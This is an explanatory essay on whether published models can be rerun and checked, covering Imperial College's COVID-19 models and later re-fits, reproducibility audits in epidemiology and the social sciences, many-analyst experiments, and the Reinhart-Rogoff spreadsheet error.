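Assuming a constant R after lockdown can distort a model's results. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 infections on the first day of lockdown are in people who stay at home and infect an average of 0.3 others each, and 100 are in key workers who infect 0.95 others each, all within their own group. The average R is then 0.37. In the next generation, key workers make up a larger share of the infected, and the average rises to 0.47, then 0.64, then 0.81, although nobody has changed their behaviour. A model that allows only one value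 of R after lockdown cannot reproduce this fall and rise, so its other estimates have to shift to compensate, possibly those for the days before lockdown.

On 13 June 2020, Eglen ran the code behind the *Nature* paper. *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020) reports that the run took about six hours and reproduced all the main findings, including the estimate that the measures had prevented 470,000 deaths in the UK by early May. Only one minor figure was missing, because its code was not in the repository. The certificate warns that the check does not establish whether the analysis is correct.

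### Report 41

Imperial returned to the question in December 2020 with Report 41, by Knock and colleagues. Their model followed age groups in each of seven English regions through infection and hospital, with 684 separate counts per region. They concluded that only full lockdowns had brought R below 1. The virologist Julian Tang called the report a timely reminder of how the UK could have done better in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report 41 from the Imperial MRC Centre* (2020).

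Outsiders had much more to work with this time. Ferguson says the code for Imperial's newer models is public and his group archived every run for SPI-M-O, together with its data and parameters. Report 41 came with the data the team had fitted. Wood and Wit (2021) used those data in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* and took some details, such as the number of care home residents, from Imperial's public software. But they wrote their own version of the model. Fitting Imperial's version took more than 100 days of processor time, which is impractical for repeated checks. Theirs was about 10,000 times faster.

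Report 41 used a series of connected straight lines to describe how much people's contacts spread the virus. The slope could change at only 12 points, mostly dates of government announcements. Wood and Wit replaced the lines with a flexible curve and then made further changes one at a time.

| Version of the model | R just before the first lockdown |
|---|---|
| Report 41 as published | Well above 1 in every region |
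| Flexible curve instead of straight lines | About 1 |
| Also a shorter time between one infection and the next | About 1, crossing slightly later if anything |
| Also corrected delays before hospital admission | Below 1 for some days already |
| Also a curve with much less smoothing | Still below 1 for some days |

Reading the papers that Report 41 cited revealed problems with its delays. Report 41 used an average of 4.6 days from infection to symptoms, but its source gave 5.5, and a review of several studies gave 5.8. It also used an average of 4 days from symptoms to hospital, but in the source that was the median, the time by which half of the patients had gone in. For the kind of distribution the model assumed, the average is the median divided by 0.69, so the source's medians of 4 days for women and 5 for men imply an average of about 6.5. With averages of 5.8 and 6.5 days, the time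 from infection to hospital grows from 8.6 days to 12.3, so the same admissions imply infections nearly four days earlier. The government was adding measures every few days in March 2020, so a four-day shift was enough to change which of them appeared to have worked.

Wood and Wit also objected to how much random noise the model allowed in the data. If the model predicted 200 hospital deaths in a day, chance would make the figure vary by about 14, but Report 41's settings allowed 140. With that much noise allowed, data that conflict with the model's assumptions have little effect on its results.

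Wood and Wit's own results have weaknesses. Their model fits the hospital data imperfectly, especially in the north, and leaves out infections that patients caught in hospital. Wood's first method assumes that the fatality rate stayed constant, although he calculates that allowing for better treatment would shift the peak by no more than a day. According to both papers, lockdown did reduce transmission further. Wood and Wit think it is impossible to tell which measure brought R below 1, because five came within three weeks.

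The best independent evidence is an antibody survey that asked infected people when their symptoms had begun. According to Wood and Wit, it puts the peak in infections about nine days before lockdown, and R below 1 four days before. That is some five days earlier than Wood's own estimate, though both have infections falling before lockdown. Hospital figures in Ferguson's statement suggest that the later date is closer. Newly diagnosed patients rose from 2,836 in the week of 16 March to 9,117 the following week. If patients were admitted nine days after infection, infections were probably still growing fast for much of the week to 20 March.

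### How the modellers answered

Knock and colleagues published a revised Report 41 in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021. According to Wood and Wit, it assumed a shorter time between infections and estimated the noise instead of fixing it, and its estimate of R in London now fell below 1 before the first lockdown. But it kept the straight lines and the uncorrected delays, reached essentially the same conclusions and did not mention Wood and Wit's work.

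In his evidence to the Inquiry two years later, Ferguson does not discuss Wood's re-fits, but he gives a partial answer to them. He writes that a scenario his group produced in late March 2020 overestimated the effect of the 16 March measures and so predicted an earlier peak in infections than the one observed. This would count against Wood if infections had been measured at the time, but the national infection survey began only after the first wave had peaked, and the date of the peak is a model's estimate.

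He also argues that the word "lockdown" obscures the issue. People had to cut their contacts about as much as they did, he says, whether by law or by choice, and he thinks nobody will ever know whether a more voluntary approach would have been enough in the UK. In Sweden, he says, people reduced their contacts almost as much as in many countries with stricter rules. Wood finds Sweden harder to reconcile with the *Nature* paper. He pointed out in *The Spectator* that its model treats the Swedish closure of colleges and upper secondary schools as if it were a lockdown.

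Ferguson's point is a valid defence of Report 9. The most intensive policy in that report resembles the measures in force by 20 March, so if infections were already falling by 24 March, the report was roughly right about what suppression would take. But Wood's result contradicts the later claim that only the final step worked.

It also weakens the best-known number from Report 41's model, Imperial's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths up to the end of November 2020 by 48%. Wood and Wit argue that the model cannot support such a figure, because it cannot separate the effect of lockdown from the weather or from people's own caution. The figure may still be roughly right, but the argument for it rests on the growth rate of infections and does not need the model. If infections peaked around 20 March, stopping their growth on 16 March would have prevented up to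 one doubling, and so up to about half the deaths.

The disagreement extends to Cambridge's model, which the government also used. According to Wood and colleagues, that model let contacts change every week after lockdown but held them constant until then. It was therefore bound to show infections rising until lockdown, so its agreement with Imperial's models about the spring of 2020 adds little evidence.

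### Errors that a rerun repeats

Report 9 did contain errors, and Ferguson lists several.

| Assumption | Report 9 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 2 to 2.6 | 2.8 to 3 |
| Infected people who need hospital treatment | 4.4% | About 3% |
| Typical stay in intensive care | 10 days | Much shorter |
| Children's chance of catching the virus | Same as adults | Lower for under-14s |
| Severely ill people who die outside hospital | None | Over 3,000 at home and many more in care homes |

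None of these was a programming mistake, so Eglen's rerun reproduced them all. Report 9 gave the values for R₀, hospital treatment and intensive care, so a doctor who knew how long patients were staying in intensive care could have challenged the third row without seeing the code.

Opening CovidSim settled the suspicion that a bug had produced the result, and it exposed no error that would have overturned Report 9. It also let outsiders find out which assumptions drove the numbers, which Imperial had not had time to do. Wood and Wit found the serious errors in the later analyses by comparing the assumptions with the cited papers and refitting the public data. For that they needed the data and a full description of the model more than a working program.

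Wood and Wit could not check some of Report 41's other delays, which govern how quickly patients move through hospital, because Imperial estimated them from confidential records that the two could not get. If Imperial also used a median instead of an average for one of these delays, outside researchers cannot find the error.

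## How many published models can be rerun

Imperial's pandemic model passed its rerun, but it was among the most scrutinised programs in the world, and Microsoft had helped to tidy its code. Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024) tried to rerun the work in 193 papers on more ordinary epidemic models in *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*.

They searched Google Scholar for infectious disease modelling papers, including preprints, released between January 2020 and August 2022. From almost 8,000 results, they took 100 papers at random and the 100 most cited. Seven papers were in both groups. The median paper had 21 citations in the random group and 653 in the most-cited group.

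For each paper, the team set up two virtual machines, simulated computers with a freshly installed operating system, one running Windows and the other Linux. A program often works on its author's computer because of files and software the author has forgotten about, and running it on a clean machine reveals this. They followed any instructions included with the code and fixed trivial faults, such as a wrong file path. They set no time limit, and some runs took weeks.

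A paper counted as fully reproducible if the code produced every graph, table and number in the main article, and as partially reproducible if it produced at least one graph or number. The team also counted a result as reproduced if random numbers or different data seemed to explain a mismatch. Even under these generous rules, they reproduced only 4 of the random papers in full and another 8 in part. Among the most cited papers, they reproduced 11 in full and 22 in part.

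### Why most of the papers failed

Henderson and colleagues also recorded which papers linked to data and which linked to code. Those counts and the rerun results together show how far an outsider would have got in trying to rerun the models in each group.

| What an outsider would have found | Random papers | Most cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| No link to data or code | 33 | 20 |
| Data but no code | 48 | 32 |
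| Both, but no result reproduced | 7 | 15 |
| Both, with some results reproduced | 8 | 22 |
| Both, with all results reproduced | 4 | 11 |

Far fewer papers shared code than data. Among the random papers, 67 linked to data and 19 to code. Among the most cited, 80 linked to data and 48 to code. Every paper that shared code also shared data, so nearly half of the random papers gave outsiders some data but no code to run on it.

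Among papers with released code, the team could at least partly rerun 12 of the 19 random papers (63%) and 33 of the 48 most cited (69%). It could fully reproduce only 21% of the random group and 23% of the most cited. The most cited papers were more likely to have released code, but their code was hardly any more complete.

Only one paper failed because the team could not get proprietary data. Often the code produced only some of the published results, or relied on scripts that the authors had not released. Some authors had posted only an example to illustrate their method. In a few cases the code ran without trouble but gave different numbers from those in the paper.

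That single case probably understates how much closed data matter. A modeller who works with confidential hospital records has less reason to post code that nobody else has the data to run, and the resulting paper would fall in the table's first row, among those nobody tried to rerun. Closed data could therefore have been the main obstacle for up to a third of the random papers, but they cannot easily explain the 48 that linked to data and left out the code.

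A link to data also does not prove that outsiders could get the exact inputs. Public databases change and modellers clean what they download, so a link to a dashboard does not replace the saved dataset. A paper may also use other data that it does not link to. The best way to check is to run the code, which nobody could do for the papers without code. The counts of 67 and 80 papers with data links are best read as upper limits on how many supplied their full inputs.

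### What pandemic papers left out

Other researchers have counted how many modelling papers include code or data, without running the models. Their figures for code are close to Henderson's for random papers, but their figures for data vary widely.

Zavalis and Ioannidis (2022), in *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models*, examined 1,338 open-access papers from 2019 and 2021. They used a program that searches for phrases such as "code" together with "available", and it flagged 21.5% of the papers as sharing code and 24.8% as sharing data. They then checked a sample by hand. About 83% of the papers flagged for code did share it, but so did about 10% of those not flagged. Correcting for these errors raises the share for code to 26%, and the same correction raises the share for data to 41%. Sharing hardly changed between 2019 and 2021, although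 Covid papers in 2021 were more likely to share code than papers on other diseases (25% against 14%, before the correction).

In *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)* (2023), four reviewers checked 46 early Covid modelling papers, mostly preprints, against a list of 22 questions. By their count, 70% of the papers gave the input data, 39% gave the parameters and 25% gave the code. Only 19% explained clearly how all the parts combined to produce the results. The reviewers agreed least on the questions about data, probably in part because they were unsure what counted as input data. A simple epidemic model may use only a few parameters taken from other studies, and some reviewers may not have counted those. Such differences in definition could explain much of the gap between 41% and 70%.

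Many papers also left out information that readers need even when the code is available. In *An Evaluation of Prospective COVID-19 Modeling*, Nixon, Jindal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 136 papers that predicted the course of the US epidemic, all but 17 of them from highly ranked journals. Half of the papers did not quantify the uncertainty of their predictions, and only 13% included a sensitivity analysis. More than a third listed no limitations in their discussion or conclusion.

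These omissions make missing code a more serious problem, because readers without the program can rely only on the authors' own tests, and most of these papers reported none.

### Social science, management and physics

Data can be hard to get even in fields that work under less time pressure than epidemic modelling. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) took a stratified random sample of 600 papers that 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018. Data were available, publicly or on request, for only 24% of them. According to the published version, analysts assessed 143 papers and could reproduce 105 at least approximately, meaning that the reproduced effects were within 15% of the original ones and the p-values, which measure statistical significance, were within 0.05.

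The accepted manuscript breaks these results down by what the analysts had to work with. With the authors' data and code, they at least approximately reproduced 88% of papers. When they had only the data and wrote new code from the paper's description, the rate was 73%. When they had neither and rebuilt the dataset from its original sources, the rate was 38%, and they reproduced only 11% of papers exactly.

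So in social science, losing the authors' dataset seems to do more damage than losing their code, the reverse of what Henderson's counts might suggest. (The three groups contain different papers, so some of the difference may come from the papers themselves.) The two findings are compatible because the models differ. A typical social science result is a regression, a standard statistical calculation that a competent reader can often rewrite from a paragraph of text. The many small decisions made in cleaning the data are much harder to recover. An epidemic model may run on public death counts but contain hundreds of lines of code that reflect its author's own choices. Wood and Wit rewrote Imperial's Report 41 model, but they had an unusually full description to work from.

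This suggests that the most useful thing to publish depends on the forecast. It is probably the code for a simulation fitted to public figures, and the data for an economic forecast based on tax records.

Closed data were the main obstacle at the journal *Management Science*, which began requiring authors to disclose data and code in 2019. Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, organised more than 700 reviewers to check nearly 500 articles from before and after the change. Under the new policy, reviewers who had the data and suitable hardware and software fully or largely reproduced more than 95% of articles. But they could not get some or all of the data for 29% of articles, and the rate for all articles was 68%. If 95% of the remaining 71% had succeeded, the overall rate would have been about 67%, so inaccessible data explain nearly the whole shortfall.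 Materials were significantly more available, and the success rate significantly higher, than before the policy.

Political science shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) sampled 384 quantitative papers from three leading journals, eight per journal per year from 2010 to 2025. Their AI system used the language model Claude to coordinate the process and decide what to try when something broke, and fixed programs to handle the files and do all the calculations. It compared each number in a paper's regression tables with the code's output, rounded to the same number of decimal places. People reviewed the failures.

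Xu and Yang estimate that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted a joint transparency initiative in 2015 and 2016, and 79.8% afterwards. Almost all the failures came from missing or restricted data. When their system could get usable materials, it fully reproduced 237 of 251 papers (94.4%), whatever their age.

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who rerun published studies, reports similar success in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). Its volunteers checked 110 papers from 2022 and 2023 and reproduced the results 85% of the time. The institute treats this as an optimistic upper bound, because all 12 journals that published the papers required authors to share data and code, and the sample overrepresents papers that use public data. Most teams also chose their own paper from a short list.

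| Rerun project | Papers | Success among all papers | Success where materials were accessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues, random | 100 disease modelling papers | 4% in full, 12% at least in part | 21% in full, 63% at least in part |
| Henderson and colleagues, most cited | 100 disease modelling papers | 11% in full, 33% at least in part | 23% in full, 69% at least in part |
| Miske and colleagues | 600 social science papers | Not tested on all papers | 88% at least approximately |
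| Fišar and colleagues | Nearly 500 management articles | 68% fully or largely, under the policy | Over 95% fully or largely |
| Xu and Yang | 384 political science papers | 30% before the initiative, 80% after | 94% in full |
| Institute for Replication | 110 economics and political science papers | 85% | Nearly all papers had materials |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each project defined success differently, but the differences between fields are probably too large for definitions alone to explain. Social scientists who get the authors' files can nearly always reproduce the main numbers, whereas Henderson's team usually could not reproduce a whole paper even with the authors' code.

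Some of that gap must come from the kind of work involved. Xu and Yang checked only regression tables, not the figures and simulation results where an epidemic model's main findings usually appear. Henderson and colleagues report that, in a 2018 study, Victoria Stodden and colleagues could not reproduce any of 55 articles in computational physics, where simulation is common. That study strictly limited computing time and drew on a single journal, so its result is probably too pessimistic for the field as a whole. Still, it would be a mistake to expect a 94% success rate from climate, energy or epidemic models just because their authors have posted some files.

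### Rules that work on paper

Journals have responded to these problems mainly by writing rules. In Henderson's two groups, 34 papers appeared in journals with a rule about code, and only 18 of those had a working link to their code. The 34 papers were somewhat more likely than the others to release code, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

Part of the explanation is that Henderson and colleagues counted a journal as having a rule if it required a statement about availability, which an author can write without releasing anything. *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)* notes that many journals accept a statement promising the data and code "on reasonable request". Peer review also made little difference to four preprints in that study that later appeared in journals. One met a single additional checklist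 item on publication, and the other three met none.

Data-sharing rules seem to work better when somebody checks the files. Xu and Yang distinguish availability policies, which require authors to deposit their data and code, from verification policies, under which the journal or a third party runs the files before publication. They attribute the rise in reproducibility in political science to both, especially verification. Comparing papers from before and after a policy cannot prove this, because researchers' habits were changing anyway and the files for older papers have had more time to go missing.

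The Institute for Replication has slightly better evidence on timing. It found that the share of papers with replication files in the 12 journals it studied rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021-23. At journals that appointed a data editor to enforce the policy and test the files, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment. A general change in habits would probably have been more gradual.

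Few journals check papers, partly because checking takes work. The institute's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper, though that included testing alternative analyses as well as rerunning the original. With Xu and Yang's system, checking may soon take people much less time. In a second test, they used it to run standard diagnostic checks on 215 results from 92 studies. It failed only where the archive of files was missing. If machines can do most of the work, the remaining obstacle is files that researchers have not released.

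### What a successful rerun leaves open

The Institute for Replication's teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. One analysis contained large numbers of duplicated observations. Others mislabelled the treatment group or used a different statistical model from the one described in the paper. Some of these errors did not affect the conclusions. Because 85% of results came out as published and a quarter of the papers had coding errors, at least some of the papers that passed the rerun must have contained a mistake. The true share with errors is probably higher, because only about 30% of the papers included the raw data and the code used to clean them.

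The files also let the teams test the conclusions. When they reanalysed the same data in other reasonable ways, 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and pointed in the same direction. Results were no more robust when papers came with raw data or cleaning code as well as the finished dataset. This is only weak evidence against the idea that openness improves the original work, because nearly all the papers were already fairly open. The finding fits better with the idea that open files help others find weak results, especially as the more experienced teams found more of them.

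None of the projects that reran models compared a forecast with what later happened, so they can't show whether models that rerun also predict better. To test this, someone would have to score forecasts from papers that rerun and papers that don't, over the same weeks and places. Even then, modellers who share working code may be more careful, so their forecasts could be more accurate even if sharing had no effect.

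Judging the accuracy of published forecasts would be difficult, partly because modellers often publish too little to score. Nixon and colleagues found that a quarter of the papers forecasting no more than four weeks ahead never compared their predictions with later data, and more than half showed predictions made from only one date. Of the papers that measured their errors, a third did not compare their model with anything else. Yet in September 2021 only a quarter of the models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub beat its simple baseline at predicting cases, although three-quarters beat it at predicting deaths. A paper could therefore include perfect code and report a small error for one month, even if its model does worse than repeating the latest figure.

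Half of the short-range papers by teams that took part in the hub showed predictions spread over more than two months, compared with 17% of short-range papers overall. The hub's common format and time stamps probably encouraged this, but the teams that joined may have been more rigorous to begin with.

Journal papers also leave out many of the models that governments use. Nixon and colleagues found that most of the models informing American decisions in real time had not been published in the literature by August 2021, because their makers were busy updating them and peer review was slow. Journal rules on data and code do not apply to a model until its authors submit a paper, and by then the decision it informed may be a year old.

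## What happens when many teams analyse the same data

Anyone who reruns a model repeats every choice its developers made. To see how much those choices matter, researchers have given one dataset and one question to many independent teams and compared the answers. Every team has the same data, so any disagreement comes from how the teams analysed it. These experiments suggest how much experts would still disagree if a government published everything.

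### Red cards and skin tone

In the best-known experiment, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and all the referees they had played under in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams worked alone, then commented on each other's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own methods.

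The teams gave their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median answer was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

The extreme answers exaggerate the disagreement. Fifteen of the 29 answers fell between 1.21 and 1.39, and the team that got 2.93 gave an interval from 0.11 to 79, so its estimate was very uncertain. The overconfident teams are more worrying. One gave a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.21 and another gave 1.70 to 1.72. Someone who read only one of these analyses would have thought the answer was known to within a hundredth or two.

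Silberzahn and colleagues could not readily explain the spread in results by the analysts' expertise, prior beliefs or ratings of each other's work. The teams had used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. One team leader found that the effect might have disappeared for some teams because they controlled for club and league. The dataset listed each player's club only at the time of collection, although the red cards went back over whole careers, so the analysts argued about whether anyone should use the club variable. Full access to the data allowed them to find this problem but not to fix it, because the dataset did not include the players' earlier clubs.

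### Immigration and social policy

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues ran a larger experiment and tried harder to explain the spread in results (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 2022). They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Each team submitted its plan before running its models. All the researchers became co-authors whatever they found, so nobody had a reason to look for a striking result.

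The teams ran 1,253 models that produced results. About a quarter showed a significant fall in support, 17% showed a significant rise, and the rest showed no clear effect. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

Breznau and colleagues then listed 166 features of the models and teams, from the statistical method to the researchers' views on immigration, and used the 107 that at least three teams shared to predict the results. Research design choices explained 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results, the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

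The teams' choices must still account for their different results, because each team's code started from the same data. Either the list missed the choices that mattered, or the choices mattered only in combinations, which are hard to detect with so few teams. In either case, an outsider who knew a team's main choices could not have predicted its answer. An assumptions log is useful when one or two assumptions drive a result, as the fatality rate did in Imperial's Report 9, but for an analysis like this one an outsider would need the code.

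The organisers also reran every team's code. Some teams changed their results after learning that their code contained mistakes or did not match the model they had described. No team chose to change its answer after seeing everyone else's.

### Finance and neuroscience

In finance, Menkveld, Dreber, Holzmeister and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. Their paper, *Nonstandard errors*, uses that term for how much estimates vary between researchers, whereas a standard error measures how much they would vary between samples. The 2021 working paper, *Non-standard errors*, found that the two kinds of error were about the same size. If they are also independent, the total uncertainty is √2, or about 1.4, times what a single team reports. The teams underestimated this extra uncertainty. It shrank after they received peer feedback, and the published version found it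 smaller for work that was easier to reproduce or that reviewers rated more highly.

Seventy teams of neuroscientists tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the images in the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

### Whether vague questions are to blame

Critics of these experiments say the answers varied because the organisers asked vague questions, which the teams interpreted differently. Two sociologists who read the reports from the teams that analysed the football data found at least four interpretations. Some teams simply compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players got red cards. Most wanted to isolate bias by referees, so they adjusted for things like the player's position. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few deliberately tried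 unusual methods.

The sociologists chose referee bias as the question and ran 486 defensible versions of the model. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.06. Among the original teams it was about 0.18 without the two teams that had very high answers, and 0.45 with them. Among ten teams that were clearly asking about bias, it was 0.10. A precise question therefore seems to remove about half of the disagreement that remains without the two outliers, and perhaps more. Even so, about a third of the 486 versions produced no significant effect.

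Even if the teams had agreed, their answer could still have been wrong. The dataset counted the games each player had played but not the minutes, so none of the 486 versions of the analysis could account for playing time. The sociologists calculated that a fairly small unmeasured difference between players could make the effect insignificant.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar criticism of the immigration experiment. The survey had six questions on different policies and the organisers supplied two measures of immigration, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a situation social scientists often face, with a given hypothesis and data that look suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test. This is a good reply for policy advice, since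 ministers ask vague questions too. An official team also has to choose an interpretation, and outsiders may never learn which one it chose.

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) had 146 teams estimate how an American programme for immigrants who arrived as children affected their chance of working full time. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time.

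| Round | What the organisers fixed | Width of the middle half of the estimates | Width of the middle half of the sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the source of the data | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 records |
| 2 | Also which people to compare | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 records |
| 3 | Also a dataset that was already clean | 2.4 percentage points | Almost none |

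Telling the teams which comparison to make did not bring their estimates closer together, mainly because some teams did not follow the instructions fully. Giving them cleaned data reduced the variance of the estimates more, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The teams still disagreed when they had the same question, design and cleaned data.

The large effect of cleaning on sample sizes fits an earlier project, in which Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021) had seven researchers redo each of two published economic results. No two reported the same sample size, and many of their decisions would probably not have appeared in a published paper. An agency that releases only its cleaned data may therefore get more agreement from outsiders than it deserves, because they start from its cleaning decisions. Outsiders need the raw data and the cleaning code to test those decisions.

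Differences in the analysts' expertise are a weaker objection. The football project took volunteers, and 17 of its 61 analysts were doctoral students. But 83% of the participants in the immigration experiment had taught data analysis, and expertise did not predict their results. In the 2025 experiment, experience did not predict results either. The finance results suggest that the results of better analyses vary somewhat less, so expertise may help a little.

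Experts can agree when a problem is simple enough, but forecasts that guide major decisions are rarely that simple. Van Dongen, Wagenmakers and their colleagues gave four teams of statisticians two small problems, a comparison of two proportions and a correlation. The teams largely agreed on the conclusions but still disagreed about the right methods.

### Eight estimates of R

The closest equivalent for epidemics comes from Germany, where eight research groups regularly published estimates of R during the pandemic. Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, found that any two groups' estimates differed by 0.15 on average. That is large for a number that was mostly between 0.75 and 1.25, and the groups often disagreed about whether the epidemic was growing. They all used counts of German cases, though not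 all from the same file, and the choice of file made little difference.

Disagreement between estimates of R caused trouble in October 2020, when Markus Söder, the premier of Bavaria, cited an R of 0.57 for his state on the same day that the national public health agency put it at 0.9. Opposition politicians demanded looser restrictions. The Bavarian authorities were following both estimates and did not always say which one they were quoting.

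Brockhaus and colleagues reproduced each group's estimates and then replaced the groups' separate choices with common ones, step by step. The gaps between the estimates shrank to between 0.01 and 0.07. Much of the reduction came from using the same number of days for each estimate and the same generation time, which is the time between one infection and the next. The groups had assumed average generation times from 3.6 to 10.3 days. In the simplest epidemic model, R = 1 + rT, where r is the daily growth rate and T is the average generation time. The same 4% daily fall in infections therefore gives an R of 0.84 if T is 4 days and 0.59 if T is 10.3 days.

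Brockhaus and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to a few assumptions, unlike the immigration experiment, where a long list of choices explained almost nothing. They could do this because every group had published its estimates and most had published their code. Several of them had also worked on the estimates they were comparing, which gave them an advantage over ordinary outsiders. Evidence could help to settle the disagreement, because researchers can measure a generation time by tracing who infected whom. Wood and Wit's re-fit of Imperial's Report 41 similarly traced a disagreement to a few assumptions.

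The groups shared assumptions but were not equally cautious. Only about a quarter of the Swiss Data Science Center's 95% intervals contained its own settled estimate, published ten weeks later. British models also gave intervals of different widths. For one region, *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)* (Maishman, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 estimates of R between 0.70 and 0.94, one with a 90% interval of 0.79 to 0.80 and another with an interval of 0.44 to 1.14. Those groups used different kinds of data, which can matter a great deal. *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number* reports that one British team, using the same method throughout, got different values of R from different sources, such as cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

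### One answer from a range

When only one team has the data, outsiders see one answer and that team's own estimate of its uncertainty. They cannot tell where the answer falls in the range that other competent teams would have produced. Two of the 89 conclusions about immigration, picked at random, would differ 55% of the time. A government that had given the data to only one team would have had about a one in four chance of hearing that immigration reduces support for social policy, without knowing that most of the conclusions contradicted this.

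Open data let outsiders see the range of answers, but not which one is right. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* suggests that disagreement between methods may be a reason to use several at once. But Brockhaus and colleagues warn that when groups make different assumptions, it is unclear what assumptions an average of their answers rests on.

An average can also look far more certain than it is. Suppose each team's error has one part from the shared data and another from its own choices. If each part has a size of 1, a single team's error is √(1 + 1), or 1.41. Averaging 164 teams reduces it to √(1 + 1/164), or 1.003, because the errors from the teams' choices partly cancel out but the error in the data does not. If each team had its own dataset, the average's error would be 0.11. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025)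 criticises earlier projects for combining their results with standard methods designed for separate datasets. In this example, those methods would make the average look about nine times more precise than it is.

Producing a range of results from many teams used to take months or years of coordination, but AI has made it much easier. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had large numbers of AI analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data, and did this for three datasets, varying the language model and the framing of the prompt. The results varied widely, and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about the hypothesis. Anyone who has the data can now do something similar for an official analysis. If the data are confidential, the official team could do it and publish the spread of results without releasing any individual records.

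*The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that people can use contradictory results to make science look unreliable, and cites research arguing that this tactic has delayed action on climate change. Someone who dislikes a forecast could also run many analyses of open data and publish only the one that suits them best. But other researchers can use the same data to show that the result is an outlier.

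## Four influential analyses and when their data came out

In the many-analyst experiments, every team had the data from the start. Outside such experiments, people who want to check an analysis may get its data on publication, years later or never. Access differed in each of four cases: Reinhart and Rogoff's study of government debt, a *Nature* paper on the cost of climate change, the risk model behind a British rail contract, and Surgisphere's studies of Covid-19 patients. The Surgisphere studies were not forecasts, but they changed drug trials.

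### Government debt and growth

In January 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff released a short paper called "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted each year of each country's history into four groups by government debt relative to GDP, then calculated average growth in each group. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged 4.1% a year when debt was below 30% of GDP and 2.8% in the two middle groups. Above 90%, it averaged −0.1%.

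*Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010) described the past, but politicians used it to predict what would happen to countries whose debt passed 90% of GDP. Herndon, Ash and Pollin report in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013) that Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was the only evidence on the effects of high debt in Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House passed. George Osborne, the UK Chancellor, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited it often.

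Reinhart and Rogoff's data spreadsheets were online by October 2010, as an archived copy of Reinhart's web page shows (Econbrowser, *Reinhart and Rogoff defend themselves*, 2013). The spreadsheets gave each country's debt and growth, with sources, but not which series, years and methods the paper had used. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the published numbers from them. Robert Pollin, one of the two professors who worked with him, at first assumed that Herndon had to be wrong (World Economic Forum, *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion*, 2013).

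Herndon then asked the two economists for their working spreadsheet. They sent it on 4 April 2013, and he, Pollin and Michael Ash posted their critique 11 days later.

The economist Dean Baker had emailed Reinhart for the data earlier, in 2010, and got no reply. Rogoff (2013) confirmed this in an addendum made two years later to *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*. By Rogoff's account, Baker's email had called Reinhart "the junior author", and her husband advised her that one does not answer that sort of message. Rogoff also says that the journal did not require data with such short papers, and that only a handful of the others in the volume included them. That is a reasonable defence by the standards of 2010, but the episode shows that when data are shared only on request, a critic's access can depend on whether the author likes the critic's email.

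### How 2.2% became −0.1%

With the spreadsheet, Herndon and colleagues could trace how the result was calculated. A formula that should have covered 20 rows covered only 15, so the averages left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debts above 90% of GDP in the period, but Belgium did for 25 years, more than any other country.

Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded some early post-war years of high debt, 1946-50 for Australia and Canada and 1946-49 for New Zealand. New Zealand's economy had grown by 7.7%, 11.9% and 10.8% in three of its four excluded years and shrunk by 9.9% in the other. Its only remaining high-debt year was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. They kept 1946-49 for the United States, although its economy shrank in three of those years as the country demobilised.

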